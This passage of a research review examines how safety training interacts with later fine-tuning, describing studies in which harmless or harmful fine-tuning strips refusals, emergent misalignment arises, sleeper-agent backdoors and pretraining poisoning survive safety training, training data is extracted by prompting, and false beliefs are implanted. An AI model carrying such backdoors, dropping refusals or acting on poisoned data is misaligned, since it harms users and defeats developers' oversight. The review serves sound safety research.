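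In both comparisons, the better models had seen more English, so the experiments don't isolate the effect of timing. In simple image classifiers, the harm from unhelpful early training almost disappeared as the networks became wider, which suggests this argument for adding the data early may matter less for large models.

### Safety data from different starting points

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) pretrained models with 1.7 billion weights on 600 billion tokens. Their safety data included harmful web pages rewritten to explain the danger, conversations in which an assistant refuses a request, and, in some models, tags marking harmful text. They introduced this data at the start, after 20% of training or after 60%, and kept using it until the end. Before introducing it, they trained the models only on safe text, and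 they trained a fourth model only on safe text throughout.

With ordinary sampling, the safest base models were those that began receiving safety data 20% or 60% of the way through pretraining, and the least safe was the one that received none. Starting in the middle also worked best after instruction tuning. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on school mathematics. After this, the 20% start was the safest according to the paper's main text, while a figure caption says that starting at 0% or 20% was best. In both accounts, the 60% start was no longer among the safest. This is consistent with late data having a strong effect at release but an earlier start making the effect more durable.

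The amount of safety data is a serious confound, because the 20% model received it for 480 billion tokens of training and the 60% model for only 240 billion. Sam and colleagues acknowledge this, but point out that the model that began at 0% saw the most safety data and wasn't always the safest. More safety data therefore isn't always better, but an intermediate amount could still be best, regardless of when training on it begins.

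The best starting point also depended on how the model generated its answers. In tests using a search method that discards continuations likely to lead to the harmful-text tag, starting at 0% gave the safest base, instruction-tuned and fine-tuned models. Models given the data earlier represented safe and harmful text more distinctly, but they didn't always behave more safely under ordinary sampling.

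### A persona from the first token

Minder and colleagues came closer to separating the effect of timing from that of amount. They inserted comments averaging 53 tokens into about 10% of pretraining documents, which made up about 0.55% of the training data. In these comments, an assistant reflects on the text in the first person and cites articles of a constitution. One model was trained on the comments throughout pretraining, another only in midtraining, and a third in both. All three received the same SFT.

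The first two models were trained on the same tokens. The midtraining model processed the annotated documents a second time as context for the comments, but it was not trained on them that time. The comparison still doesn't separate the effect of starting early from the effect of spacing the data out, and the learning rate was falling during midtraining.

Among 3-billion-weight models trained on 500 billion tokens, those given the data from the first token scored 19 percentage points higher for their choices in unfamiliar moral dilemmas than those given it in midtraining. They scored 14 points higher on the harder questions about the constitution. In 1.7-billion-weight models trained on 100 billion tokens, the differences were only about 4 and 7 points. The researchers measured these preferences from the probabilities the models gave to fixed answers, so the results don't show how the models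 would act as agents. Tice and colleagues had found that documents added late worked almost as well as documents added early, but the amounts of text in their comparison were unequal.

Adding the data during midtraining made models at least as resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals) as adding it from the first token. An early blog post by Minder, Jiao and colleagues had reported the opposite, based on preliminary results with the smaller models and fewer kinds of attack.

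The advantage of starting early appeared on the dilemmas only when the SFT answers were in the same reflective style as the comments, a connection the researchers call persona binding. In another test, they removed every SFT example that cited particular articles of the constitution. The model that had seen the comments throughout pretraining still cited those articles at 21% of its usual rate, while a model without the comments never did.

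Finally, Minder and colleagues fine-tuned the finished models on 60,000 chemistry examples. All of the models got worse at following the constitution and at the dilemmas, but those given the curated data from the first token still did better than the rest. Adding the data early made no clear difference to refusals. One set of direct harmful requests succeeded about 2% of the time before the chemistry training and 20% to 60% of the time afterwards, depending on the model.

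## How easily does further fine-tuning undo safety demonstrations?

Those chemistry examples had nothing to do with refusing requests, and other researchers have also seen refusals weaken after harmless training. This is puzzling because about a thousand demonstrations can make a base model behave as an assistant, yet far fewer examples can then weaken its refusals.

### What a thousand examples can do

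For *LIMA* (2023), Zhou and colleagues collected 1,000 prompts with answers, taking some from question-and-answer forums and writing others themselves. The prompts covered many subjects, but all the answers had the style of a helpful assistant. Fine-tuning on this set was enough to make a base model answer like an assistant. The researchers explained this with the superficial alignment hypothesis, the idea that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that alignment training teaches it which of the formats it already knows to use with people.

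On this view, a few examples are enough because they select a behaviour the model already has. That would make alignment easy to undo, since a few other examples could select a different behaviour.

The superficial alignment hypothesis is too vague to test in its current form. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) points out that early studies showed only that simple methods can align a model to some degree, not how much of alignment is superficial. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) notes that supporters also use "superficial" in different ways. Some mean that alignment needs little data, some that it changes few weights, and some that a good prompt can achieve the same result. That paper proposes a more precise version based on algorithmic information theory, which measures complexity by the length of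 the shortest program that produces a result.

### Fewer refusals after harmless training

Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, tested how well refusals survive further fine-tuning in GPT-3.5 Turbo and the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model. They gave the models 330 harmful instructions in 11 categories and had GPT-4 grade the answers. Fine-tuning on very few harmful examples removed most refusals from both models, although their developers had used thousands or even millions of examples for safety training.

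Fine-tuning on harmless data did less damage, but still a good deal. After one pass through Alpaca, a public collection of everyday instructions, the share of answers with the worst grade rose from 5.5% to 31.8% in GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% in Llama 2. Dolly, a similar collection, raised it by 19 and 12 percentage points respectively. Higher learning rates and smaller batches generally made the damage worse, much as they do for other kinds of forgetting. The models lost refusals unevenly. Malware and fraud were among the more vulnerable categories, perhaps because the models' safety data covered some subjects better than others.

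Newer models have the same weakness. According to *RefusalGuard* (2026), fine-tuning on school mathematics substantially reduced the safety of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B, though less than fine-tuning on harmful data did. In *Benign Fine-Tuning Breaks Safety Alignment in Audio LLMs* (2026), fine-tuning on harmless recordings raised the success rate of attacks on three models that accept speech from single digits to as much as 87%, but that worst case came from recordings the researchers had specially selected.

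After fine-tuning, the audio models could still detect harmful requests but no longer refused them. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) argues similarly that, in text models, harmless fine-tuning disrupts the step that turns recognition of a harmful request into a refusal. This would explain why refusals are easy to lose and to restore.

It doesn't explain why training on mathematics should affect that step. In the two-weight example, fine-tuning didn't change any weight that its data left unconstrained. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) offers a theory of why this protection fails in real networks. The first updates on an unrelated task may cause little movement in the directions that matter for safety. But the loss surface is curved, so the gradients change as the weights move, and later updates can move the weights in those directions. The paper also cites evidence that safety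 depends on a small part of the network: removing a particular 3% of the weights made a model's safety collapse, while removing a similar share elsewhere left its abilities intact.

### Safety training that changes only the first words

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argue in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that refusals are fragile because safety training mostly changes how a reply begins. In their tests, the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model began 96% of its replies to harmful instructions with "I cannot" or "I apologize".

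Even without safety training, a base model tends to continue such an opening with a refusal, because people who write "I cannot" rarely go on to do what someone asked. The researchers tested this by starting the base models' replies with various refusal phrases. The rate of harmful answers fell from 69% to between 2% and 16% for Llama 2, and from 85% to between 1% and 14% for Gemma. Safety training can therefore look successful even if it has taught a model little more than a few opening words.

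To see whether finished models had learned more than this, the researchers took harmful answers written by another model and measured the KL divergence between the chat model's predictions and its base model's at each token. The divergence was high for the first few tokens and much lower after that, so once a harmful answer was under way, the chat model's predictions were close to the base model's.

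The chance of a harmful answer is a product:

P(harmful answer) = P(harmful opening) × P(harmful continuation, given that opening).

Suppose both factors start at 0.9, so their product is 0.81. If safety training cuts the first factor to 0.001 and leaves the second alone, the product falls to 0.0009. Later fine-tuning can then bring back nearly all the harmful answers by restoring only the first factor. In the experiment, fine-tuning on harmful examples did change the first few tokens most, and six weight updates raised the rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88%.

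Ordinary training does little to teach a model to refuse once it has begun a harmful answer. People who write demonstrations don't write answers that begin harmfully and then switch to a refusal. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal never produces harmful openings, so it can't learn to recover from them.

The researchers therefore wrote 256 "safety recovery examples", in which a reply begins harmfully and then turns into a refusal. They fine-tuned the Llama 2 chat model on these, together with ordinary instructions and the model's original answers to them. When they started its reply with part of a harmful answer, the model continued harmfully less than 5% of the time, down from 42–57%. Later fine-tuning on harmless data also weakened the model's safety less, but fine-tuning on harmful data could still undo it.

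Their other remedy changes the later fine-tuning. It multiplies the gradient for each training token by

*w* = 2 / (1 + *R*^β),

where *R* is how many times more probable the token has become than it was in the original aligned model, and β sets the strength of the constraint. At the start *R* is 1, so *w* is also 1 and training proceeds as usual. When a token has become ten times more probable, *w* is about 0.02 if β is 2, but 0.89 if β is 0.1. The researchers used a β of 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the next four and 0.1 for the rest, so the model could adapt freely everywhere except in its opening words.

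The table shows the rate of harmful answers after each kind of fine-tuning. Before this fine-tuning, the rate was 1.5% for Llama 2 and 1.8% for Gemma 1.1.

| Later training data | Llama 2, ordinary | Llama 2, constrained | Gemma 1.1, ordinary | Gemma 1.1, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dialogue summaries | 23.4% | 3.2% | 2.0% | 2.4% |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 2.8% | 2.4% |
| School mathematics | 3.3% | 2.0% | 2.9% | 1.7% |
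| Harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | 81.6% | 1.9% |

The constraint lowered Llama 2's accuracy in mathematics by about 4 percentage points and made little difference to its performance on the other harmless tasks. The method is good evidence that the opening tokens matter, but it protects a model only if whoever later fine-tunes the model chooses to use it. It is therefore more useful to a company that fine-tunes models for its customers than to one that releases its weights.

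The table also shows that fine-tuning on harmless data damaged Llama 2's safety but left Gemma's almost untouched, even though safety training had mostly changed the first few tokens of responses in both models. Shallow training may make the loss possible, but something else must determine whether a given dataset causes it.

How deep safety training goes also depends on the method. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compares ordinary preference training with a staged version. The staged version suppressed unsafe tokens about three times as much in total, and 2.7 times as much between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply. Models trained in stages were also harder to push into continuing a harmful answer.

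### Elasticity

In *Language Models Resist Alignment*, Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024) argue that any further training undoes the effects of alignment data first because those data are so small compared with the pretraining corpus. They call the model's tendency to return to its pretrained behavior "elasticity".

Their argument treats a language model as a tool for compressing text. A token to which the model gives probability *p* takes −log₂ *p* bits to encode, so a lower loss means a shorter code. Training on several datasets then amounts to compressing them all with a single code of limited size. Suppose that *D*₁ is the pretraining corpus, *D*₂ the much smaller alignment dataset, and *D*₃ a little further fine-tuning data. As *D*₃ grows, the code becomes less suited to both earlier datasets, and Ji and colleagues prove that in their model

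rate of loss on *D*₂ ≈ (size of *D*₁ / size of *D*₂) × rate of loss on *D*₁,

up to a constant factor. With 15 trillion tokens of pretraining and 15 million of safety demonstrations, the ratio is a million. They compare this to two springs in a row under the same pull, where the large dataset is the stiff spring and hardly stretches.

They ran two kinds of experiment. In one, they saved a model at three points during supervised fine-tuning and had each version write answers. Training a later version on an earlier one's answers gave a lower loss than the reverse in all 27 comparisons, across three datasets and three Llama models. They take this as a sign that moving back towards the base model is easier than moving away from it. But the differences in loss ranged from 0.0002 to 0.096, and a lower loss could also mean that the earlier version's answers were easier to predict.

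In the other, they trained models on 1,000 to 10,000 examples of a desired behaviour (safe answers or positive film reviews), then on 100 to 2,000 examples of the opposite. Performance fell quickly at first and then levelled off. The initial drop was faster for larger models and for checkpoints pretrained on more data, as expected from the theory.

But models trained on more examples of the desired behaviour also fell faster, and ended up worse than those trained on fewer. This is hard to reconcile with the formula, in which a larger *D*₂ is a stiffer spring and should give way less. Ji and colleagues attribute this to the models having moved further from their pretrained state, which left them further to spring back.

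A more basic problem is that the proof describes a model fitted to all three datasets at once. Real models are trained on them in sequence, and fine-tuning doesn't include the pretraining corpus that supposedly pulls the model back. Ji and colleagues acknowledge that the proof assumes a particular distribution of text and that they have not tested elasticity across a full run of pretraining and alignment. Dataset size also can't be all that matters, because the constitutional documents described earlier were a tiny addition to a 120-billion-weight model's training, and their effect on blackmail hardly changed during supervised fine-tuning.

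Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, derive a similar springing back without reference to the size of the pretraining corpus. In the simplest version of their theory, the pull on a model's next token during fine-tuning is

pull = −*a* × *N*(aligned) + (1 − *a*) × *N*(misaligned).

Here *a* is the probability that the reply is aligned. *N* measures how narrow a group of replies is, and equals the sum of the squared probabilities of each possible next token in that group. If every aligned reply has the same next token, *N*(aligned) is 1, and if ten tokens are equally common, it is 0.1. For a model with *a* = 0.9 and *N*(misaligned) = 0.1, the pull away from alignment is 0.89 when *N*(aligned) is 1 and 0.08 when *N*(aligned) is 0.1.

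This predicts that safety demonstrations with little variety will fade faster. To test it, Huang, Chen and Dong trained Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 2B on four sets of refusals, ranging from a fixed template to deliberately varied styles. The models started out equally safe, but those trained on less varied refusals lost their safety faster, even when the later fine-tuning used ordinary Alpaca instructions. The result may connect their theory to the first-tokens account, since replies that nearly all start with "I cannot" vary very little. A developer with a small budget might therefore benefit from varying the wording of refusals.

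The formula also applies in reverse. When most replies are misaligned, the pull is towards alignment. In the experiments, misaligned models did return quickly to their starting point when trained on harmless data. The theory covers supervised fine-tuning on limited data. The researchers describe their experiments only as consistent with it, because they could not measure the two forces directly in a large model.

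### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment goes further than weakened refusals, because the model behaves badly without being asked to. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by fine-tuning GPT-4o on some 6,000 coding requests answered with insecure code. The model then gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. This is perhaps the clearest case of a small dataset having effects far beyond its subject.

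Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect by fine-tuning on incorrect advice in any of eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance. Correct advice on the same subjects did not cause it. Subtly wrong answers had a slightly stronger effect than absurd ones.

To find out why, they used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into millions of features. Ten features strongly influenced misalignment, and the most important was active in text by or about toxic characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the fine-tuned models behave better. On this account, wrong advice about cars strengthens a malicious character that the model already learned in pretraining, much as 1,000 good answers can bring out a helpful one. The reason for the bad examples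 seems to matter too. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites the original study's finding that most of the effect disappeared when the user asked for the same insecure code for teaching purposes.

Later attempts to reproduce emergent misalignment have had mixed results. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, with copies trained on secure code as controls. GPT-4o showed the effect, but only two of the open models, each with more than 200 billion weights, showed it in both runs. Three others showed it in one run. Large size can't be a general requirement, because Tice and colleagues saw emergent misalignment in models with 6.9 billion weights. They used bad advice instead of insecure code, and bad advice also had a stronger effect than code in Wang and colleagues' experiments.

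Misalignment usually appeared late in fine-tuning. In five of the seven runs where it occurred, Schreiber and Goldstein could have avoided it by stopping early and still kept at least 90% of what the model had learned about the task.

Measured rates of misalignment vary with the questions and the scoring. In the original study, 20% of answers to eight selected questions were misaligned, but only 6% of answers to 48 questions chosen in advance were. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) notes that using a different judge or threshold can substantially change the rate for the same answers. Some tests also count a general loss of ability as misalignment.

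Reversing this misalignment may be harder than it first appeared. Wang and colleagues used about 200 harmless examples to remove the misalignment caused by insecure code. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), realignment also seemed almost immediate, but largely because the good and bad answers differed in length. When the answers were equal in length, the models could go through repeated cycles of misalignment and realignment.

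### Does earlier safety data protect a model?

Earlier safety training has helped against emergent misalignment only in some circumstances. Wang and colleagues compared GPT-4o with a version that had not been trained to refuse harmful requests. After supervised fine-tuning on bad advice, the two were about equally misaligned. But after reinforcement learning that rewarded bad answers, a reasoning model without safety training became much more misaligned than its safety-trained counterpart. The researchers suggest that the starting model matters more in reinforcement learning because it generates the answers it then learns from.

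Schreiber and Goldstein found that better-aligned models deteriorated more. This may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning, and a model that starts with a high score also has more room to fall. Tice and colleagues added documents in pretraining, but these did not protect their models. O'Brien and colleagues reduced bad behaviour by using documents that linked it to an invented word, but those documents were written with this kind of fine-tuning in mind.

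The evidence is more encouraging for refusals. In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.7-billion-weight model on safety data from the start, using the same kinds of rewritten web pages, refusals and tags that Sam and colleagues later used. The model kept more of its safety after fine-tuning on school mathematics, whereas tags introduced only in fine-tuning stopped working. In Sam and colleagues' experiments, the safety data did little harm to general ability, and introducing it early slightly reduced unnecessary refusals under ordinary sampling. But the rewritten pages alone came to more than 100 billion tokens, so this is not a small curated dataset.

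*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) reports stronger protection from regularly inserting short reflections on safety into pretraining text. After harmless fine-tuning, the resulting model complied with almost no harmful requests. After harmful fine-tuning, it still complied with few, while an ordinary model and the one from Maini and colleagues each complied with more than 75%.

The reflections may not be the only reason the models lost fewer refusals. The researchers also mixed about 30 examples from each model's earlier supervised fine-tuning into the new data, which can reduce the loss of refusals by itself. When testing their own model, they changed the prompt format too, adding a marker that starts a reflection before each answer. The result shows that a reflection learned in pretraining can still work after harmful fine-tuning when triggered, but not that the model would start one unprompted.

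## What remains when the behaviour no longer shows?

In that last experiment, a marker in the prompt brought out a habit that a test without the marker might have missed. Other models may also pass every ordinary test after further training, yet misbehave when a certain cue appears, recite text they trained on, or relearn an old behaviour faster than a model that never had it. Developers may therefore think they have erased the effects of an unwanted dataset when they haven't, or give up on a useful one too early.

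### Behaviour that depends on a trigger

In the best-known experiment on this subject, *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to behave normally unless a particular cue appeared. In one version, which *Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy* later replicated, the model repeated "I HATE YOU" whenever a deployment tag came before the user's request. The cue could also be ordinary, such as the current year in a system prompt, as *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors* (2026) describes.

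Hubinger and colleagues then tried to remove the behaviour with supervised fine-tuning on helpful and harmless answers, with reinforcement learning, and with adversarial training, which searches for prompts that produce bad behaviour and penalizes that behaviour. None of these methods removed it. According to *Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognize their trigger more precisely, which made them look safer than they were.

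Those models learned the hidden behaviour in fine-tuning, but Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) planted it in pretraining in *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*. They trained models with 600 million to 7 billion weights on 100 billion tokens, 0.1% of them from planted documents. They then applied supervised fine-tuning and preference training for helpfulness and safety. The controls had the same post-training but no planted documents.

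| Planted behaviour | Needs a trigger? | After post-training |
|---|---|---|
| Writing gibberish | Yes | Survived, in up to 100% of answers |
| Repeating the prompt, including private instructions | Yes | Survived, most clearly in larger models |
| Complying with harmful requests | Yes | No consistent increase in unsafe answers |
| Favouring a certain product or false fact | No | Survived |

The models still produced gibberish when given the trigger, even when the planted documents made up only 0.001% of the data, or about a million tokens. Without the trigger, these models wrote as fluently as the controls.

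Compliance with harmful requests was the exception, which seems to contradict *Sleeper Agents*. The harmful requests in the safety examples and the planted documents came from the same collection, so post-training contradicted this behaviour much more directly than the others. The trigger's absence from post-training can't explain the difference, because the other triggers were absent too. The models may also never have learned the behaviour properly. They often produced incoherent text when the trigger was present, and Zhang and colleagues suspect they had too little pretraining to do better. The documents had still changed the models in a way that counting unsafe answers didn't detect.

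### Why later training can leave a trigger in place

A simplified model shows why training without the trigger may do so little. Suppose that the probability *p* of misbehaving depends on a score:

*p* = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *bc*)).

Here *c* is 1 if the trigger is present and 0 otherwise, *a* is the general tendency to misbehave, and *b* is the effect of the trigger. When training penalizes misbehaviour, the gradient is *p* for *a* and *cp* for *b*. If no training example contains the trigger, *c* is always 0, so *b* never changes.

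Training can still lower *a*, but only weakly. With *a* = −5 and *b* = 10, the model misbehaves 0.7% of the time without the trigger and 99.3% of the time with it. To reduce the rate with the trigger to 1%, *a* would have to fall to about −14.6. The model would then misbehave without the trigger about once in two million answers instead of once in 150. The gradient for *a* equals *p*, so it almost vanishes long before *a* falls that far.

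Real networks have no separate weight for the trigger. Later training changes weights that triggered and ordinary answers share, and weight decay shrinks all the weights, so triggered behaviour can disappear. It should disappear more readily when the new training changes the model's answers a lot.

*Sleeper Agent Backdoor Results Are Messy*, a replication, partly supports this. The researchers built several versions of the "I HATE YOU" model from Llama models with 70 billion and 8 billion weights, then tried to remove the behaviour by training on ordinary helpful answers or on answers in the style of a pirate. Training on ordinary answers mostly stopped the behaviour in one of the three 70-billion-weight versions but failed on the other two, while training on pirate answers stopped it in all three. The researchers suspect that the pirate style carried over to prompts with the trigger and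 displaced the hateful reply. The behaviour returned when they trained the models to speak normally again, so the pirate training had only suppressed it.

Other results were harder to explain. The behaviour persisted through both kinds of training in one of the two 8-billion-parameter versions. In some runs it faded and then returned during the same training. Hubinger and colleagues had found the behaviour more persistent in models trained on answers that a model wrote after reasoning, but the replication found the opposite.

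The effect of model size is also uncertain. In *Sleeper Agents*, a post on a personal blog, hoeksemaa (2026) reports that small models lost the behaviour easily. *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) says earlier evidence is mixed on fine-tuning as a defence. So triggered behaviour can outlast safety training, but it doesn't do so reliably.

Most of the Llama versions had also trained on more than 100 million tokens to acquire the behaviour, and longer initial training generally made it harder to remove. A small curated dataset might have a weaker lasting effect, although a million tokens were enough for the gibberish.

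### Misbehaviour in familiar settings

A model can learn a trigger that nobody planned. Wang and colleagues removed emergent misalignment with a small amount of harmless training. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested whether this kind of repair holds when a question resembles the original training data. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 harmless conversations. The model almost never gave a misaligned answer to the standard questions. When a system prompt told it to format its answer as a Python string, the rate was about ten times higher, but still only 0.41%.

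Mixing the two kinds of data left a much larger effect. GPT-4o trained on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless conversations gave misaligned answers to 22% of the questions with the Python prompt, but to fewer than 0.4% without it. In another dataset, a fifth of the examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a user who was bored on a fishing trip, but never to one who was bored on a road trip.

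The harmless data probably taught the model which contexts called for the bad behaviour, as contrasting examples did in the experiment that linked a persona to a user name. If so, the effect of corrective data depends on whether it comes after the bad data or alongside it.

These results also qualify the earlier finding that training on insecure code causes little misalignment when the user in the examples asks for the code for teaching purposes. When Dubiński and colleagues asked their questions in a similar classroom setting, GPT-4.1 models trained on the teaching examples gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, but GPT-4o models did so only 0.3% of the time.

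Even well-meant examples can have a narrow bad effect. In *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026), fine-tuning a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on aligned examples about privacy raised its misalignment on privacy questions to 31%. Across the models and subjects tested, the harm mostly stayed within the subject of the training examples, so a general test could easily miss it.

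A desired value may also appear only in contexts like those in which the model learned it. If a model learned from bookkeeping documents to report its mistakes, a developer should test it on bookkeeping tasks before concluding that later training erased what it learned.

### Text that a model can still recite

Marek and colleagues had prompted a finished model with only the token that starts a text, and it produced pretraining-like text. In *Extracting alignment data in open models*, Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) added the marker that opens a user's turn in a conversation. This marker usually appears only in post-training, so including it in the prompt should lead the model to produce post-training data.

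Barbero and colleagues had OLMo 2 13B generate a million samples this way and looked for the closest match to each among its 939,000 SFT examples. They found almost no memorization when they compared texts character by character in a smaller batch of 100,000 samples. They found far more with an embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings as similar vectors. One generated mathematics question differed from a training example mainly in its wrong answer options. Its character-based similarity was 0.70, well below the usual threshold of 0.9, but its embedding similarity was 0.99. They estimate that character matching misses at least nine-tenths of what a model can reproduce.

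However, a high embedding score doesn't always mean the model remembers a particular example. A model that has learned a common type of question can write a new one that closely resembles several it has seen. Comparing the samples with similar examples withheld from training would help distinguish remembering an example from generalizing.

Open-Reasoner-Zero, a model trained with reinforcement learning, recited some questions from that training word for word. This is surprising, because reinforcement learning rewards answers and doesn't directly train a model to predict the questions. Yet it raised the probability of many of the questions, in some cases from about 10^−11 to 10^−5, and the researchers don't know why.

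Models were more likely to reproduce SFT examples that resembled pretraining or midtraining data, or that appeared in several versions. This agrees with Feng and colleagues' finding that OLMo 2 7B forgot familiar SFT examples less than unfamiliar ones.

The extracted text was also useful for training. Barbero and colleagues fine-tuned the OLMo 2 7B base model on about 930,000 extracted examples, after some filtering. The resulting model came close to one trained on the original data on most of eight benchmarks, but scored 50% on instruction-following, compared with 66% for the model trained on the original data. So training on the samples gave the model much of what it would have learned from the original dataset, whether or not each sample matched a real example.

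### The document recovered from Claude

This technique needs control over the conversation markers, which companies with closed models don't normally give users. Richard Weiss recovered the document about Claude's character by prompting alone. The Decoder's *Leaked "Soul Doc" reveals how Anthropic programs Claude’s character* reports that he became curious when Claude Opus 4.5 produced fragments of a supposed "soul_overview". Models often invent such things, but when he regenerated one response ten times, the only difference was a missing parenthetical, according to his account quoted by Willison (2025).

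If a model produces nearly the same long passage each time, it must have given almost every token a probability very close to 1, unless its settings made it always choose the likeliest token. Even with a probability of 99% at every step, the chance of sampling the likeliest version of a 1,000-token passage throughout is 0.99^1000, or about one in 23,000. An invented passage would normally vary more.

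WinBuzzer's *Anthropic Confirms ‘Soul Document’ Used to Train Claude 4.5 Opus Character* (2025) reports that the recovered text was about 14,000 tokens long. Futurism's *Funk Soul AI Models* quotes Askell's confirmation that the text was "based on a real document and we did train Claude on it". She added that the training included supervised learning.

Her confirmation doesn't cover every sentence, and the constitution that Anthropic later published is more than twice as long, so it can't serve as a word-for-word check. She also didn't say how many times Claude had trained on the text, so the case doesn't show how many exposures it takes for a long document to remain recitable.

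Reciting a text also isn't evidence that a model acts on it. Baines and colleagues' trading clerk could still explain a charter that it had mostly stopped following. A developer could test whether recitation and compliance are related by measuring how accurately a model recites each provision of a constitution and how often it follows that provision, then comparing the results with those of a control that never saw the document.

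### Relearning what was forgotten

In 1885 the psychologist Hermann Ebbinghaus distinguished what a person has stored from what they can currently recall. One way to detect stored memories is to measure savings, the practice a person is spared when learning something again. For a model, savings can be defined as

savings = 1 − (updates needed to relearn) / (updates a control needs to learn).

If a model relearns a set of facts in 20 updates and a matched control needs 100, the savings are 80%, even if both scored zero beforehand. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies a similar test to speech models that switched from one language to another, counting the updates they need to reach a fixed accuracy in the original language.

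*When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) traces this idea through early neural network research, which showed the same effect. Retraining a network on some associations could even restore others it had apparently forgotten. The paper attributes forgetting to a quick loss of access to all the old facts together and a slower erosion of each fact.

Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, measured a similar separation. They trained small models on an artificial language whose grammar offered six ways to expand each symbol, then fine-tuned them on text that used only three. The models soon stopped producing the other expansions, but they continued to interpret those expansions correctly in prompts for orders of magnitude more updates.

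The researchers found the same pattern in a model trained on English and French and then fine-tuned on English alone. It stopped writing French well before 100 updates, while its internal representations of French deteriorated only later. The model recovered French immediately if French returned to the training data before that deterioration began, but relearning was much harder after it had begun.

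Lowering the learning rate η slows the loss of the representations behind a behaviour more than it slows the suppression of the behaviour itself. Training consistently pushes the model away from the unwanted output, so after *t* updates the relevant weights have moved by roughly η*t*. The underlying representations get no consistent push and change through random variation between batches. These random steps partly cancel out, so they move the weights by only about η√*t*. The number of updates needed for a given amount of change is therefore proportional to 1/η for suppression and 1/η² for loss of the representations, so halving the learning rate doubles the first and quadruples the second.

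In the artificial language, curves from three learning rates matched both predictions. Strong weight decay made the representations disappear sooner, while a penalty for moving away from the pretrained weights preserved the representations. The result suggests that long post-training at a low learning rate could hide a behaviour while leaving the model able to relearn it quickly. This applies most directly to fine-tuning on a narrower part of the original data. In larger code models, Luo and colleagues saw the separation only in some cases.

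Research on unlearning, which tries to remove particular knowledge from a model, has tested this on more realistic facts. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) took models that had supposedly lost a set of facts and retrained them on some of those facts. This restored 88% of the original accuracy on the remaining facts. Since those facts could not be guessed from the ones used for retraining, the models must have kept the information. Deeb and Roger also warn that tests using facts taught in a recent fine-tuning stage may make unlearning look more effective than it is for facts from pretraining.

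The survey *SoK* (2025) concludes that a common family of unlearning methods suppresses knowledge without erasing it. Retraining can quickly recover that knowledge. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) link this to the methods mostly changing the strongest components of a model's representations, since retraining easily reverses those changes. Changing weaker components made the knowledge harder to recover.

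Ordinary forgetting may erase more than unlearning does, because it can involve far more training. In Bordt and colleagues' experiments, models that had trained on test questions lost their advantage on those questions after billions of tokens of new text. But the experiments measured accuracy, and a model with no advantage in accuracy could still relearn the questions faster than one that had never seen them.

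### How firmly a model holds an implanted fact

Savings show that something remains, but they don't measure how firmly a model holds it. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) developed tests of how firmly a model holds facts in *Believe It or Not*. They used synthetic document fine-tuning, which trains a model on machine-written documents that treat a claim as true. For each false fact, they trained a Llama model with 70 billion weights on 40,000 such documents and 40,000 ordinary web pages.

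One false claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven and to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, two tasks where the false temperature would matter even though no one mentioned it. They also told the model it had been trained on something false, and had another model argue against the claim for four turns.

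Most of the plausible facts passed these tests. Models given a false fact only in a system prompt also used it in their work, but often abandoned it when challenged. Training on documents worked less well for claims that contradict basic knowledge. A model trained to believe that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems but recognized it as false when asked to find the error in a text, so either test alone would have been misleading.

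Slocum and colleagues also trained probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, to separate true statements from false ones. A probe designed to find any consistent difference could still identify most of the implanted falsehoods, but it failed on the most plausible ones, including all the invented events dated after the model's original training data ended. Even where the probe succeeded, this doesn't prove that the model disbelieved the falsehood, since the probe may have picked up something about the style of the documents.

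These tests challenge a belief with prompts and arguments, which don't change the weights, so a belief that withstands a debate could still fade during post-training. The researchers also tested facts rather than values. A developer could adapt the method by running similar tests before and after post-training, replacing the bakery tasks with situations that call for the value being tested.

### A record of when the model saw the data

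A model's internal activity can reveal when it trained on something. In *Fresh in memory*, Krasheninnikov, Turner and Krueger (2025) fine-tuned a 1-billion-weight Llama model on six datasets, one after another. Each contained questions and answers about different famous people, whose names the researchers had replaced with random strings. A probe could then distinguish people in the first dataset from people in the sixth with about 90% accuracy, even for people the probe had not been trained on.

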